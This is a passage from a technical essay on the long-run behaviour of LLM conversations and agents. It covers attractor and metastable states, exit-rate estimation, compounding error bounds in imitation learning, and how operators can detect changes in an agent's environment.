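Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied models from several companies in 20-turn debates. They converted each response into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and style. Conversations between copies of the same model started close together and then separated into regions typical of each model, and repeated runs ended in similar places. Their main score for separation is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the spread of one model's responses, and they treat any result above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But that distance already includes the spread within each model's responses, so practically any two sets of responses would score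 above 1. Two identical sets would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches and then stays near. Ko and Geiping say they use the word by analogy. The corresponding question for a Markov chain is whether the end states are recurrent, meaning the process is certain to return to them.

The full state of a 30-turn conversation is not recurrent, because the transcript gets longer at every turn. This is true even when two copies of a model end up repeating the same line word for word, as they did in some conversations in the forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*.

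If such a conversation went on until the window was full and old text dropped out, the repeated line could fill the whole window, and the full state could then recur. But in the finite chain of Zekri and colleagues, every full window is recurrent, including those that contain ordinary conversation, so recurrence in the strict sense does not distinguish the end states. They differ because conversations enter them easily and seldom leave, which is known as metastability. The toy model that stayed in one loop for a million steps at a low temperature behaved the same way.

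An observer can measure how metastable an end state is by counting exits. Suppose 200 conversations each spend their last ten turns in the end state and none leaves. Those 2,000 turns rule out an exit rate above about 0.0015 per turn. A rate of 0.001 would still fit the data, and at that rate the average stay would be 1,000 turns. Conversations of 30 turns therefore cannot show whether a state is permanent. A better test would continue some conversations for thousands of turns and interrupt others with an unrelated message to see whether they return to the end state.

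Agents working on a task can get trapped as well. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes results from Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. The breakdowns were not clearly connected to the context window filling up. Such a loop is close to an absorbing state, and short test runs may never reach it.

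Giving the agent a real absorbing state can greatly change its behavior over a long run. When Anthropic let the copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversation, they typically ended it after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase began.

### Situations that are rare in training

An agent's own actions also determine which situations it encounters. This causes a well-known problem in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded runs. The recordings contain only situations the expert encountered, so after one mistake the learner may be in a situation that training has not taught it to handle. Language models start out in a similar way, by learning to predict text that people wrote.

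Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 how quickly the damage can grow. Suppose a task has H steps, each step can cost the learner at most 1 compared with the expert, and in the expert's situations the learner errs with probability ε per step. The chance that it makes its first mistake at step t is at most ε. In the worst case it never recovers and loses 1 at that step and at every later one. Adding up the possible times of the first mistake gives a total loss of at most

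ε[H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the length. If ε is instead an average over the steps, the mistakes could all come at the start, and the bound is εH². For ε = 0.001, the first formula gives a loss of about 5 out of 100 on a 100-step task. On a 1,000-step task it gives about 500 out of 1,000.

In the repair example, suppose an expert follows "careful, restart", and a learner copies it perfectly when On track but pushes on when Stuck. The expert is Stuck in only 1.8% of its steps, so the learner disagrees with it in only those steps. Yet the learner fails in 7.7% of its runs, compared with 1.5% for the expert.

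The loss can grow quadratically only if mistakes are irreversible and the learner still has reward to lose at every later step. Let δ be the chance that the learner departs from the expert at some point in a run. The two earn the same reward until the learner departs, so if the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, the loss is at most Rδ. This bound is quadratic when R is as large as H and δ can be as large as Hε. An agent that earns 1 for Success and nothing otherwise has R = 1, so for a fixed ε its loss can grow at most linearly with H.

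Even δ need not grow with the length of the task. Suppose the expert and all of N candidate policies are deterministic, and one of the candidates is the expert's own policy. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with n recorded runs of full length. A candidate that departs from the expert in a share δ of runs has a chance of at most e^(−nδ) of agreeing with all the recordings. With 95% confidence, no candidate that passes has a δ above

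(ln N + 3) / n

With a million candidate policies and 10,000 recorded runs, this is about 0.0017, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) extends this kind of result to much broader classes of policies, including neural networks, if training maximises the probability of the expert's actions. If there is a reward at every step, the loss then grows linearly with the length of the run instead of quadratically.

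These conditions are hard for a deployed agent to meet. The recordings must be as long as the runs being predicted, and the set of candidates must not grow with length, as it would if the policy needed separate rules for every step. One candidate must also match the expert, which may be impossible if the expert remembers a file it changed forty steps ago but the agent's context no longer mentions it.

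Training the learner on its own runs also helps. The performance difference lemma weights the loss from each mistake by how often the *learner* visits the situation where it occurs. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations it actually reaches, and each mistake adds at most u to the loss before the learner recovers, the total loss over H steps is at most uεH. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, a method that repeatedly runs the learner and asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. Reinforcement learning also trains an agent on its own mistakes, but only on those that occur within the length of a training run. An agent trained on 200-step runs can still reach unfamiliar contexts at step 5,000.

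### When the surroundings change

So far we have assumed that the environment's transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) stay the same. In a real deployment, they can change because users change their requests, other agents adapt, and companies update the tools that the agent calls.

An agent's behavior can depend heavily on the other agents it interacts with. In a three-player game, Liu and colleagues replaced players that saw two past rounds with players that saw 80, and the whole group earned less. In Ko and Geiping's debates, when two different models were paired, their final responses were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards the region where its partner usually ended up, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about a quarter of the way.

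Some of that movement may be an artefact of the measurement. Ko and Geiping measure it from the model's final response in one earlier conversation, along a line that starts there. That response is partly random, and if it happened to be unusual, a new one would tend to lie closer to the partner's even if the partner had no influence. The differences between models are better evidence of influence, and so is the change in style. Claude Haiku's partners talked more about the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does. A forecast based on how a model behaves with copies of itself would therefore be only partly right for a system that combines models from different companies.

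In principle, adding the tool's version or the partner's memory to the full state makes the transition probabilities fixed again, but the logs contain no data on unreleased versions.

A Markov chain can still help an operator notice a change. Suppose the repair agent follows "fast, push on", and an update to its search tool halves the chance of getting from Stuck back to On track, from 0.20 to 0.10, so that it stays Stuck more often. Its success rate falls from 0.80 to 0.75. An operator who only counts successes needs about 300 runs before this drop is a little over two standard errors. Counting moves out of Stuck gives equally strong evidence after about 60 runs, and also shows which part of the agent's work the update affected.
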